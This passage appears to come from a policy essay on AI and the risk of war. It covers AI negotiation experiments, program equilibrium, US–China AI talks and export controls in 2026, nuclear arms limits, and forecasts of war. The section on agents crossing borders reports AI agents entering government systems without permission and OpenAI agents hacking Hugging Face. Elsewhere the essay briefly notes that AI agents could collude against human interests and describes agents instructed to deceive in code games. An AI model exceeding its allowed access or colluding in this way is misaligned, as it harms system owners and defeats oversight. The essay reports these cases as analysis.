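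Good ratings also don't show that a delegate served its owner well. *When LLM Agents Negotiate* (2026), which studies deals between companies and suppliers, compares AI agents with the best strategies game theory can calculate. The comparison can show whether an agent wasted value through delay or accepted a deal worse than no deal. The paper warns that delegation multiplies systematic errors as well as gains. If one model negotiated for a whole government, a flaw in it could affect all of that government's talks at once.

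Being represented by AI may be a disadvantage in itself. Godazgar, Mutzner and Yasseri (2026), in *The cost of being seen as AI in group bargaining*, had 2,234 people divide 12 points in groups of three over ten rounds. Any two players could make a deal and leave out the third. All the players were human, but the software told the others that some were AI. In mixed groups, players labelled as AI earned about 18% less, mostly because they got worse terms rather than because the others excluded them. When human-labelled players faced one opponent of each kind, they initially offered the "human" 3.3 points and the "AI" 2.4.

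Telling players that the AI was acting for a human made little difference, though the experiment could not rule out a small benefit. A government that negotiated through an AI might therefore receive worse offers if its rival did not use one. The disadvantage could mostly disappear if both used AI. Players earned an average of £0.77 a round in groups where everyone had the AI label and £0.81 in groups where everyone had the human label.

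### Agents that read each other's code

Game theorists have studied a more radical way to make promises credible, in which agents show each other their code before they act. In the RAND model of the AI race, with a shared cost of 8, both countries accelerate and get 62 each, although they would get 70 each if both held back. Suppose each country hands the decision to a program that holds back if the other country's program is identical and accelerates if it is not. A country that switched to a different program would make its rival accelerate, and could then get at most 62. Neither has a reason to switch, so both hold back. Moshe Tennenholtz called this a program equilibrium in 2004.

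The trick is fragile because even a harmless rewrite of one program would make the two different and start the race. A program could instead look for a mathematical proof that its opponent will cooperate, but Glass (2026), in *The Open-Strategy Dictator Game*, notes that researchers have achieved this only in a specially designed language. He also describes a 2013 tournament in which ordinary programs received each other's code, but analysing it was so difficult that the top three finishers ignored it and played at random. According to *Cooperative and uncooperative institution designs* (2022), even institutions that can read each other's true rules do not always cooperate or clash when one would expect them to.

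Language models have made code easier to interpret. In *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games*, Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner (2025) showed models 239 programs for a repeated prisoner's dilemma and asked whether each program would cooperate with a cooperative opponent in all ten rounds. The best model was right 88% of the time, and 84% when the researchers had scrambled all the names in the code. Programs that acted partly at random were harder to predict.

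They then had AI agents write programs for two games, in ten runs of ten rounds each. Between rounds, the agents could study their opponents' previous code and rewrite their own. Agents instructed to deceive did not do substantially better than their opponents. This is encouraging, but one model wrote all the programs, so neither side had a more capable AI. Newer models are probably better both at reading code accurately and at hiding tricks in it.

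Glass replaced code with strategies in plain language. After reading the other player's strategy, one player could share a sum of money or take all of it. Claude Opus 4.6 judged what each strategy implied. In a tournament of nine strategies, the best ones shared with cooperators and took from exploiters. Strategies that always shared or always took did worse.

This result depends partly on Glass's assumption that money has diminishing returns, which he models with the same formula as the earlier example about abundance. With a prize of 60, receiving a share adds about five times as much value as giving one takes away. If players valued every unit equally, the gain and the loss would be equal, and sharing would create no joint gain. A government that wants a larger share of power than its rival is closer to that case.

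Some of the cooperative strategies also took from each other. One did not share with anyone who was generous to exploiters. Another protected unconditionally generous players by punishing anyone who took from them. Each could read the other's rules perfectly, and each classified the other as deserving punishment. Two governments that both want to reward cooperation could clash in a similar way if they disagree about how to treat a third country that trades with a treaty violator.

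Software carried out every decision in these games. A real government could show its rival one program and run another, or overrule the program when it became inconvenient. According to *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (2026), the classical theory also assumes that each program receives its opponent's exact code. Few governments would show a rival the code that controls their weapons. The experiments therefore test what agents would do if they could make binding promises, but not how two hostile states could make such promises.

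### From experiments to hostile states

Companies already use AI to negotiate contracts that courts enforce. Vaccaro and colleagues give the example of Walmart, which in 2022 used a system made by Pactum to renegotiate supplier contracts that its staff could not have handled one by one.

The United Nations has consulted the public in Yemen and Libya through Remesh, a platform that uses AI to group answers from large numbers of people. This use of AI in peacemaking was limited, because the platform helped diplomats hear from ordinary people but did not bargain with the armed groups. Claims about broader uses are still mostly predictions. For example, the 2024 paper on the Habermas machine suggests that AI mediation could help with conflict resolution, but its experiments covered only British domestic politics. Forethought expects diplomats to adopt coordination tools more slowly than businesses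 do.

The experiments differ from a negotiation between hostile states in who takes part, what they can lose and who enforces the result.

| Experiment | Participants | What they could lose | What happened to the agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tessler and colleagues | UK residents | Very little | Nobody had to act on it |
| Vaccaro and colleagues | AI agents | Points that counted towards a prize | The organizers scored it |
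| Godazgar and colleagues | American residents recruited online | A bonus that averaged less than £1 | The software paid it out |
| Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner | AI agents | Points | The software carried out the programs' moves |
| Glass | Written strategies | Points | An AI judge decided what each strategy required |

Nobody in these experiments could accept a deal, grow stronger and then break it, which is the situation that leads to preventive war in the worked examples. This is a bigger problem than the low stakes, since people often behave similarly when experimenters raise the payment. Researchers could test this situation fairly easily by letting two players divide a prize over several rounds, giving one of them much more power halfway through, and allowing that player to seize everything. They could then see whether an AI mediator or auditor made the other player less likely to attack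 early.

The evidence so far supports modest uses of AI in negotiation better than it supports using AI to reach a settlement. The Habermas machine wrote its statements in seconds, while human mediators needed several minutes, and that speed could help if AI leaves governments little time to negotiate. AI could also find trades between issues that diplomats had missed. It would help most where both sides already want a deal and can check compliance themselves, as with rules for avoiding collisions at sea. The experiments are weak evidence that rivals would trust an AI to hold their weapons permanently, which is the arrangement *Freeing Thucydides* describes.

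### Helping small groups against everyone else

Better tools for making agreements can also help people conspire. Forethought warns that such tools could enable price-fixing, organized crime and coups, and that AI companies could use them to collude against the rest of society. Plots often fail because the conspirators cannot safely sound each other out or trust each other to act, and a confidential mediator could solve both problems. *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* considers the danger that AI agents themselves could cooperate toward goals that conflict with what people want.

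Governments could collude in the same way. Kennedy sought Khrushchev's help against China's nuclear programme. A mediator that could search privately for terms both superpowers would accept might have found them, which could have led to a joint attack on China.

Forethought replies that the benefits are very large and include helping the rest of society organize against such plots. It also thinks that somebody will almost inevitably build these tools, so careful developers can do more good by starting early and influencing which versions spread. Some versions, such as open facilitation of public discussions, seem hard to misuse. Forethought still considers it an open question whether the benefits outweigh the harms.

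The reply is convincing for tools that work in public. It is weaker for confidential monitoring and negotiation, because the secrecy that would let two rivals verify a treaty would also protect conspirators. Forethought also notes that some of these tools could need a lot of expensive computing, which would favour wealthy users. A partial safeguard against conspiracy would be to let a mediator keep the parties' secrets but require it to publish the agreements it produced. Rival governments could accept that for an arms-control treaty, though it would rule out private concessions like Kennedy's promise to remove US missiles from Turkey.

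## How governments have dealt with each other over AI

In September 2026 the United States and China began a dialogue on AI and agreed to warn each other about serious AI incidents. Two months later the US government blocked another way for Chinese companies to use advanced chips. Both governments have called for AI to stay under human control, but American officials also insist that their country must stay ahead.

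### The dialogue and the incident channel

The two governments had held one earlier round of talks on AI, in Geneva in 2024. The new dialogue is part of their trade negotiations. Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI, to maintain close communication* (2026) reports that the first session took place during the eighth round. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Chinese Vice-Premier He Lifeng led the session. Stan's *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* (2026) reports that Presidents Trump and Xi met at a summit in Washington later that month and agreed to set up the incident channel and hold the next exchange by November.

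Bessent explained the American aims in a speech on 10 November. He wanted to "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems", according to *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026), and expected the two sides to compare how they test advanced models before release.

The next exchange was scheduled for 27 November, according to a Taiwanese news report, UDN's *中美人工智慧對話 登場*. Neither government appears to have announced a result by 4 December, and it is not clear that the meeting took place. EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) found no public information about who would staff the incident channel or what would happen after an alert.

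Attaching the AI dialogue to trade talks helps because the officials already meet often. But these officials don't command armed forces or intelligence agencies, and a trade dispute could interrupt the dialogue. The current trade truce runs out on 10 January 2027, according to Sky News Arabia's *الصين ترد على تحذير واشنطن لشركاتها قبيل قمة ميامي* (2026). Trump and Xi were due to meet in Miami in mid-December, for the fourth time in 2026.

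### When an AI agent crosses a border

In 2026, AI agents reached government systems they had no permission to use, including US government websites and the portal for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance system. Cases like these are an easy test of how governments respond. If an American company's agent gets into an American or Australian system, officials can question the company and ask for its records, and they have little reason to suspect an enemy. It would be harder for a Chinese ministry that found an American agent in its network, because it would have to rely on what the US government told it.

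Officials may also blame a rival too readily. Bessent claimed in a television interview on 20 November that any AI-based attack comes from Chinese models (Frudd 2026, *Bessent*). Yet agents from OpenAI, an American company, had hacked Hugging Face earlier that year. A government that believed Bessent's claim could retaliate against China for an American company's accident.

The incident channel is meant for this kind of situation, but a warning helps only if the recipient believes it. Suppose Chinese officials find an American agent in a government network and think there is a 30% chance that Washington sent it. They also expect Washington to report 90% of accidents promptly and to falsely report 20% of deliberate attacks as accidents. A prompt warning should lower their estimate to about 9%. If they expected Washington to lie about 90% of its attacks, the warning should not change their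 estimate.

Having a channel could also make an intrusion without a warning more alarming. With the first set of numbers, such an intrusion is 77% likely to be deliberate. But an AI company may not notice at once that its agent has escaped, so its government may not be able to report the accident in time. If American officials could report only half of all accidents in time, that probability would fall to 41%. The two governments could therefore make the channel more useful by telling each other how quickly their companies must report incidents.

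### Promises to keep humans in control

Presidents Biden and Xi agreed in November 2024 that humans must make any decision to use nuclear weapons, according to Centrum.cz's *O životě a smrti nesmí rozhodovat algoritmus*. Few leaders would want to give a machine that power anyway, so the promise is fairly credible but probably changes little.

Bessent described a much broader understanding after Trump met Xi in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026. He said the two leaders had agreed that neither country should launch a major military operation without human involvement, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. That understanding would also cover conventional weapons.

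The Chinese account was vaguer. Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026) quotes the state news agency Xinhua, which reported that Xi wanted the two countries to "ensure that AI remains under human control". According to Centrum.cz, the Chinese foreign ministry did not mention any specific limits on military systems. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* adds that the understanding does not appear in any written statement released after the talks. ("SI", for superintelligence, is the Trump administration's term for AI in general.)

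TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* points out that neither government has explained how the arrangement would work or how anyone would monitor it. Keeping humans in charge could mean that a commander has to confirm each strike, or that a commander approves a whole campaign and leaves thousands of individual strikes to machines. An opponent could hardly tell the difference, since a missile looks the same whether a person or a program chose its target.

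Both armed forces also have reasons to want speed. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, a research organization in Washington, told VOA that China's military has sought to use AI to make decisions faster than its adversaries. On 30 September, US Secretary of War Pete Hegseth announced plans for an Autonomous Warfare Command to expand the use of AI and drones. Frudd reports that Congress has not passed two bills introduced in June to protect human judgement in military decisions. All this makes it more likely that human approval will be only a formality, though it doesn't break the understanding, because a person could still approve each operation.

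### Chips and Taiwan

The United States first restricted exports of advanced chips to China in 2022. In November 2026 it introduced new measures against smuggling and stopped Chinese companies from renting advanced chips in third countries' data centres. The latest limits have reportedly slowed work on some Chinese models (News, *China warns against tech iron curtain of export controls*, 2026). Chinese companies can still buy Nvidia's less advanced H200 chip with a licence.

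Enforcement of the export controls is imperfect. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, told a congressional hearing on 3 December that he believed smugglers were moving computers containing his company's chips. The controls also depend on allies, especially the Netherlands, where ASML makes essential chipmaking machines. Sada El-Balad reports in *الصين وهولندا تتفقان على تعزيز التعاون الدولي لتنظيم الاستخدام العسكري للذكاء الاصطناعي* that the Dutch foreign minister opposes an American bill that would further restrict sales of this equipment to China. He and his Chinese counterpart also called for international rules on military AI and a role for the United Nations. Trump has rejected "any form of globalist regulation" of AI, according to VOA.

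A Chinese foreign ministry spokesman accused the United States of building a "technological iron curtain". Chinese companies are responding by using more domestic chips. Alibaba is training its next flagship model on chips it designed itself, and the AI company DeepSeek is reportedly using Huawei's. A News reports that Beijing has proposed export controls of its own, on Chinese AI tools that can hack and were trained with sensitive data. Such controls could reduce attacks by third parties that the two governments might blame on each other.

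American export controls on chips could make a preventive war less likely if they stop China from suddenly overtaking the United States. But American companies already lead, and a larger lead gives China more reason to fear falling permanently behind. The controls also make China's computing power harder to estimate. Nvidia and the US government know how many H200s Nvidia has sold under license, but they have to guess how many chips are smuggled and how many Huawei can produce.

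The controls may also reduce what China would lose in a war over Taiwan. Fighting would probably stop production at the island's chip factories. As Chinese AI companies learn to work without these factories' most advanced chips, they have less to lose, while their American competitors remain as exposed as before. In the earlier bargaining example, if one side's expected loss from war fell from 10% of the prize to 4%, the range of peaceful deals would shrink from 20 percentage points to 14. A deal would still be possible, but misjudgements would be more dangerous. China also buys large numbers of less advanced chips from Taiwan, so it would still lose a great deal. Capturing the factories would do little to make up for those losses, because the factories depend on foreign equipment and specialist staff.

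Governments held talks on AI without reaching an agreement on Taiwan. Trump, Xi and Russia's President Putin did not mention the island in the peace declaration they issued in Shenzhen. Croucher (2026), in *Trump, Xi, and Putin's warless peace declaration*, contrasts this omission with Chinese jets practising for an invasion.

### The end of nuclear limits

New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian strategic nuclear weapons, expired in February 2026. It had capped each country at 1,550 deployed warheads and provided for inspections and data exchanges, but much of that information sharing ended when Russia suspended its participation in 2023.

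The US government wants China to join a replacement nuclear arms agreement. The Pentagon expects China to have about 1,000 warheads by the end of the decade (Ozimek 2026, *Trump, Xi, Putin agree to peace declaration, pledge nuclear risk talks*). China has consistently refused to negotiate three-way reductions, arguing that its arsenal is much smaller than those of the United States and Russia.

In the Shenzhen declaration, Trump, Xi and Putin repeated the Cold War statement that "a nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought" and promised a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks. None of the declaration's four points is about AI, as Xinhua's *Full text* (2026) shows. The leaders set no deadline or format for the dialogue and did not commit to a new treaty, according to Gulf News' *'No winners in nuclear war'*. Putin acknowledged afterwards that nobody would have to comply, as The Korea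 Times reports in *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026).

AI gives nuclear powers a new reason to build more weapons, because they may fear it will make their existing submarines and missiles easier to destroy. A larger Chinese arsenal would be harder to eliminate in a first strike, which might make Chinese leaders less nervous in a crisis. But American planners could see the build-up as a threat and respond with one of their own, which is an example of the security dilemma. Limits and inspections would help each side tell whether the other is protecting itself against a first strike or seeking superiority.

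### Is China racing to superintelligence?

Trump has told reporters that "whoever wins SI wins", and Bessent says the United States must stay ahead. Chinese priorities look different. Drawing on most reports of official thinking in China, Mazarr concludes that experts there expect a gradual contest in which the spread of AI through the economy matters as much as the capability of the best model. They also expect China's open-source models to win lasting influence abroad, even if rival models are more powerful. China's "AI Plus" plan of August 2025 fits this view, because its main targets are for how widely people and businesses use AI.

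China's chip purchases also suggest that its government expects a long contest. Bessent says Chinese companies have ordered few H200s while China builds up its own chip industry, which he thinks is many years behind. A government that expected superintelligence to decide the contest within two or three years would probably want its companies to buy every good chip they could get, rather than accept weaker chips now for the sake of independence later.

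However, Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, said in 2025 that his company aimed to develop superintelligence. The smuggling and the foreign rentals suggest that some Chinese companies badly want more computing power than they can legally buy. Export controls make the evidence harder to interpret, because a country that can't get enough chips to race may look like one that has chosen not to. China could also be hiding a state project.

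As of late 2026, Chinese companies are competing to build the best models, but there is little sign that their government has organized a national race to superintelligence. Chinese leaders could change their priorities quickly if an American breakthrough, or American talk of winning, convinced them that falling behind was dangerous.

### How the steps affect the causes of war

The table rates each step on whether it makes governments' hidden strength and intentions easier to see, and whether it makes their promises easier to trust.

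| Step | Private information | Commitment problem |
|---|---|---|
| AI dialogue | Could help a little if the two sides compare how they test models | No effect so far |
| Incident channel | Could help in a crisis if warnings are prompt and believable | No effect |
| Promises of human control | Little help, because nobody can check them | No effect |
| American chip controls | Make Chinese computing power harder to estimate | Make it worse if they widen an American lead |
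| New military uses of AI | Add capabilities that are hard to observe | Make it worse if they promise a large advantage |
| Expiry of New START | Ends the legal basis for inspections | Removes agreed limits on future forces |
| Promised nuclear dialogue | Could help once it begins | No effect without a new treaty |

The cooperative steps deal mainly with accidents and misunderstandings. They take little effort and are worth completing, but none of them limits what either country could do with a decisive lead in AI.

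The United States could use its control of chips that China wants to address the commitment problem. For example, it could offer Chinese companies more computing power in third countries in return for limits on what both China and the United States train. Inspectors could monitor the chips there, and the host country could cut off access if China broke the deal. American companies would have to accept similar inspections, or China would have no assurance that the United States, which is ahead, was keeping to the limits. The rental ban of November 2026 works against such a deal. It makes training advanced models harder for Chinese companies today, but it also pushes them towards chips inside China that no foreign inspector can see.

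## What forecasters and experts expect

Researchers have asked experts and skilled forecasters to estimate how likely a war is. Most of the estimates for a war between great powers work out to between 0.4% and 2% a year. The estimates for a nuclear war that kills millions are lower. Few of the estimates show how AI would change the odds.

### Nuclear catastrophe

*Can Humanity Achieve a Century of Nuclear Peace?* (Williams, Karger and colleagues, 2024) reports a survey of 110 experts on nuclear policy and 41 "superforecasters", people who had made unusually accurate predictions in the past. Respondents estimated the probability that nuclear weapons would kill more than 10 million people within a five-year period by 2045. The median expert answered 5% and the median superforecaster 1%. A sample of 401 members of the public gave 10%.

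The experts' estimates varied widely, with a quarter of them saying 1% or less and another quarter saying 18.5% or more. Those who gave high figures pointed to conflicts involving nuclear powers, new military technologies and the decline of arms control. Those who gave low figures stressed that nobody has used a nuclear weapon in war since 1945, and some thought that 10 million deaths would require attacks on major cities.

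The experts answered in the spring of 2024, about 20.7 years before the start of 2045. If the annual risk r stays the same throughout, their 5% means that

$$(1-r)^{20.7} = 0.95, \qquad r = 1 - 0.95^{1/20.7} \approx 0.25\%$$

The superforecasters' 1% is equivalent to about 0.05% a year. For larger probabilities, dividing by the number of years understates the annual risk. A 40% chance over 26.5 years is an annual risk of 1.9%, but division gives 1.5%.

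The Forecasting Research Institute held a tournament with 169 forecasters in 2022. One question was whether nuclear weapons would reduce the world's population by at least 10%, or roughly 800 million people. The median probability of this happening by 2050 was 3.4% among 12 experts and 1.8% among 88 superforecasters.

These two sets of answers are inconsistent. A war that kills at least 10 million people must be at least as likely as one that kills at least 800 million, because any war that does the second also does the first. But the superforecasters of 2022 gave the larger war a 0.06% chance per year, and those of 2024 gave the smaller one 0.05%. The groups were different, and the first answered within months of Russia's invasion of Ukraine. Even so, small differences between forecasts like these probably mean very little.

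### War between great powers

Metaculus is a website that collects forecasts from anyone who wants to make them. In early September 2026, Metaculus' *Will there be a "World War Three" before 2050?* stood at 22%, with about 3,300 forecasters. At least 10 million people must die for a war to qualify. A country counts as involved only if it suffers or directly causes at least 1,000 deaths, according to the rules quoted in Mantic's *When will World War Three start?*

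The forecast was also 22% in April 2022, according to Astral Codex Ten's *Mantic Monday 4/18/22* (2022). It had risen to 31% by December 2024, and it was 25% on Metaculus in June 2026. Because fewer years remained before 2050, the same 22% implied a higher annual risk in September 2026 (about 1.1%) than in April 2022 (about 0.9%). The implied annual risk at the end of 2024 was about 1.5%.

Stephen Clare, a researcher who has studied great-power war for several years, estimates in *Great power conflict problem profile summary and highlights* (2023) that there is a 30% to 40% chance of direct conflict between great powers before 2050, and a 10% chance of a war that people could reasonably call World War III. On a narrower Metaculus question, Stevens's *Will there be a US-Russia war before 2050?* (2021), 406 forecasters put the chance at 10% in October 2025.

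Williams and colleagues also asked about fighting between the United States and China that kills at least 500 people before 2030. The table shows all these forecasts on the same scale.

| Event | Who forecast it, and when | Median, with the middle half of answers where published | Annual risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear weapons kill over 10 million people by 2045 | Experts, 2024 | 5% (1–18.5%) | 0.25% |
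| The same | Superforecasters, 2024 | 1% (0.15–2.3%) | 0.05% |
| Nuclear weapons kill 10% of humanity by 2050 | Experts, 2022 | 3.4% | 0.12% |
| The same | Superforecasters, 2022 | 1.8% | 0.06% |
| US–China fighting kills 500 people before 2030 | Experts, 2024 | 10% (1.3–30%) | 1.8% |
| The same | Superforecasters, 2024 | 6% (2.8–14%) | 1.1% |
| World War III before 2050 | Metaculus, September 2026 | 22% | 1.1% |
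| US–Russia war before 2050 | Metaculus, October 2025 | 10% | 0.4% |
| Direct great-power conflict before 2050 | Clare, 2023 | 30–40% | 1.3–1.9% |
| World War III before 2050 | Clare, 2023 | 10% | 0.4% |

The annual figures are comparable only if they cover similar events. A naval battle between the United States and China that killed 5,000 people would count toward the question about 500 deaths and Clare's figure for direct conflict, but not as a world war. A nuclear war between India and Pakistan could kill 10 million people without involving any of the strongest powers.

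Some of the disagreement is real, though. Metaculus' *How much will world population decline after World War 3* (2021) has a median forecast of 4.65%, or about 380 million people. If there is a 22% chance of a world war before 2050, and half of such wars would be at least that bad, the chance of losing at least 380 million people is about 11%, or 0.5% a year. A war that large would almost certainly be nuclear. The superforecasters put the annual chance of a nuclear war that kills only 10 million at a tenth of that. Their number deserves more weight, because the population forecast comes from 26 people and the middle half of their answers runs from 1.25% to 38.5%.

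### Surveys that do not measure probability

Some of the most alarming figures come from surveys on whether people expect a war. *Welcome to 2036* (Aylward, Engelke and colleagues, 2026) reports on a survey of 447 strategists and foresight specialists, which the Atlantic Council, an American think tank, conducted in November and December 2025. According to IFLScience's *450 Experts Predict What The World Will Be Like In 2036*, 41.2% expected another world war, meaning a conflict between great powers on several fronts, to break out within ten years.

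The 41.2% is the share of experts who answered yes, not the chance of war they saw. If they had all put the chance at 40%, every one of them could have answered no, and at 55% they could all have answered yes. Read as a probability, 41.2% would imply an annual risk of about 5%, which is hard to believe after the long peace since the Korean War.

The answers are also hard to reconcile. Only 22% of respondents expected anyone to use a nuclear weapon in the same ten years, so nearly half of those who predicted a world war must have expected it to stay conventional. The year before, about the same share had predicted a world war, but 48% had expected nuclear use. The sample in the Atlantic Council's *Global Foresight 2036* (2026) was also lopsided, with 231 American citizens and one Chinese citizen.

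Polls of the public have the same problem. Cyprus Mail's *The polls predict war within five years, but that is not likely* (2026) reports that between 40% and 46% of people in the United States, Britain, France and Germany think a world war is likely within five years. These polls are useful measures of what voters fear, which may affect what governments do.

### Forecasts that depend on AI

A forecast for this dispute would compare the chance of war when one country is close to superintelligence with the chance when none is. Metaculus' *Five years after AGI, will there have been a World War III?* comes closer than the other questions. In November 2024 its median forecast was 10% and its mean was 13.5%, but only 36 people had answered.

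That answer doesn't show whether forecasters expected AGI to raise or lower the risk of war. If the question covers only the five years after AGI, 10% is an annual risk of 2.1%, higher than the 1.5% implied by the main Metaculus question at about the same time. But the title could also include a war that began before AGI. If forecasters expected AGI to take ten years, the 10% would cover fifteen years, and the annual risk would be only 0.7%.

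A better version would still need careful interpretation. Williams and colleagues point out that when people say how an event would change their forecast, they don't necessarily mean that the event would cause the outcome. A war over Taiwan could destroy the chip factories and delay AGI by years. Worlds with early AGI would then tend to be ones that had avoided that war, so they might look peaceful even if AGI itself made war more likely.

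Oscar Delaney, an AI policy researcher, thinks that a country that developed superintelligence alone would be more than 50% likely to gain a decisive strategic advantage. Fearon, who doubts that AI could defeat a nuclear deterrent, would presumably put the probability much lower. Forecasting war would also require estimating whether rivals would see the advantage coming and whether they would attack to prevent it.

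In the Institute for Security and Technology's *Safety Takes a Back Seat*, 76% of 42 experts on nuclear and other unconventional weapons also expected AI to affect nuclear deterrence or strategic stability, but they did not say by how much. Williams and colleagues asked about a more specific worry, that ballistic missile submarines might become easier to detect. The median participant said that this would not change the risk of a nuclear catastrophe. That gives Fearon some support, though a rival's AI tracking every submarine at once would be a much bigger change than submarines becoming easier to detect.

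The same survey gives some idea of how likely nuclear powers are to cooperate. The median expert thought a secure network for the leaders of all nuclear-armed states to talk in a crisis would cut the risk of catastrophe by 25%, but saw a 15% chance that governments would set it up on a timetable that required a decision within about three years. Superforecasters put that chance at 10%. Both groups saw a 5% chance of states signing a treaty to stop producing nuclear bomb material. An agreement between the United States and China to limit AI would be a much bigger commitment than a crisis network and would need new methods of verification, but it would involve only two governments, and they might want it more. A chance well below 50% seems reasonable for such an agreement in the next few years, but the nuclear figures don't support a more precise estimate.

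### How good the forecasters are

Superforecasters earned the name by doing better than experts and intelligence analysts in tournaments where most questions were resolved within about a year. Nobody has a comparable record on great-power war, because forecasters have had no such war to predict.

Waiting for results will not help much in judging these forecasts. The superforecasters put the probability of avoiding a nuclear catastrophe for 20 years at 99%, and the experts put it at 95%, so 20 years without one would favour the superforecasters by a factor of only 1.04. In a 2005 survey of 79 security experts, the median forecast was a 20% chance of a nuclear attack within ten years. None happened, but if the chance really was 20%, there would still be no attack four times out of five.

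Longer-range forecasts on related subjects give mixed evidence on whether expertise helps. The psychologist Philip Tetlock, a co-author of the nuclear study, collected predictions from specialists and generalists in 1988 and 1997. When he and his colleagues scored them decades later, the specialists had done better at predicting which countries would get nuclear weapons, but not which borders would change.

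Annual surveys of smaller crises should be easier to score. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Five Takeaways From CFR's 2026 Conflict Risk Assessment* reports that experts judged 28 of 30 possible conflicts to be at least 50% likely in 2026, including a crisis between China and Taiwan. If those judgements were accurate, at least about 14 of the 28 should happen. A much lower count would suggest that experts overestimate the danger when they are given a list of possible conflicts to rate.

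It is also hard to forecast well across many linked questions. Williams and colleagues discarded at least one answer from 50 of their 151 participants because it contradicted the participant's other answers or written reasons. For example, a forecaster cannot consistently say that the risk would be lower than their overall estimate both if an event happened and if it did not. Participants took care over the surveys, spending a median of nine hours on them, but most would probably do worse on questions about superintelligence.

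Forecasters and experts have a poor record of predicting AI progress. In the 2022 tournament, superforecasters gave AI a 2.3% chance of reaching gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and AI experts gave it 8.6%. Systems from OpenAI and Google DeepMind reached it in July 2025. One surprise is limited evidence, but it matters because any forecast of war before 2050 implicitly includes a forecast of AI progress.

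Suppose the annual risk of war is 1% normally and 2% once AI starts to shift power between states. Someone who sees a 20% chance that AI will be shifting power throughout the next ten years should put the risk of war in that decade at about 11.3%. Someone who sees an 80% chance should put it at about 16.5%. Their forecasts differ by about five percentage points because they disagree about AI, even though they agree on the annual risk of war in each case.

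### Whether old base rates still apply

Clare's earlier work estimated the risk of great-power war from its historical rate while allowing for the possibility that the rate has fallen. He considered one hypothesis that such wars still break out about twice a century, or 2% a year, and another that something such as nuclear deterrence has made them much rarer. He started with 65% confidence in the first. It implied only a 21% chance of the 77 years without a great-power war that he counted from 1945, so he lowered his confidence in it to 35%. Together, the two hypotheses implied a 45% chance of a great-power war by 2100, or about 0.8% a year. His estimate would have been higher if he had counted the Korean War as a great-power war.

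The long peace is not evidence for or against a third hypothesis, that AI will raise the risk of a large war from now on. Someone who believed this in 1945 would have expected the same peace as everyone else until AI became powerful. Forecasters therefore have to judge the hypothesis by theory, simulations and comparisons with past shifts in power.

How much to adjust the risk depends on whether it comes from the passing of time or from technological change. Suppose a decade brings the century's worth of technological progress that MacAskill and Moorhouse consider likely. At 1% a year, ten ordinary years carry a risk of about 10%. If all the risk came from technological change, that decade would carry a century's risk, or 63%. If half came from technological change and half from the passing of time, the total would be about 42%.

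History gives little support to the idea that the risk of war rises in step with the pace of change. Technology and the world economy changed much faster after 1945 than in the 19th century, but large wars did not become more frequent. Fast progress might also leave the balance of power much the same if it reached every major power at about the same time. Forecasters can therefore sensibly start from the historical rate of large wars and adjust it upward according to how far ahead one country seems likely to get.

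Forecasters should apply that adjustment to the historical rate, not to the Metaculus figure. The Metaculus page lists the approach of AGI and superintelligence among the factors that make a world war more likely, so its 22% forecast probably already includes some risk from AI. Raising the forecast to account for AI would count that risk twice.
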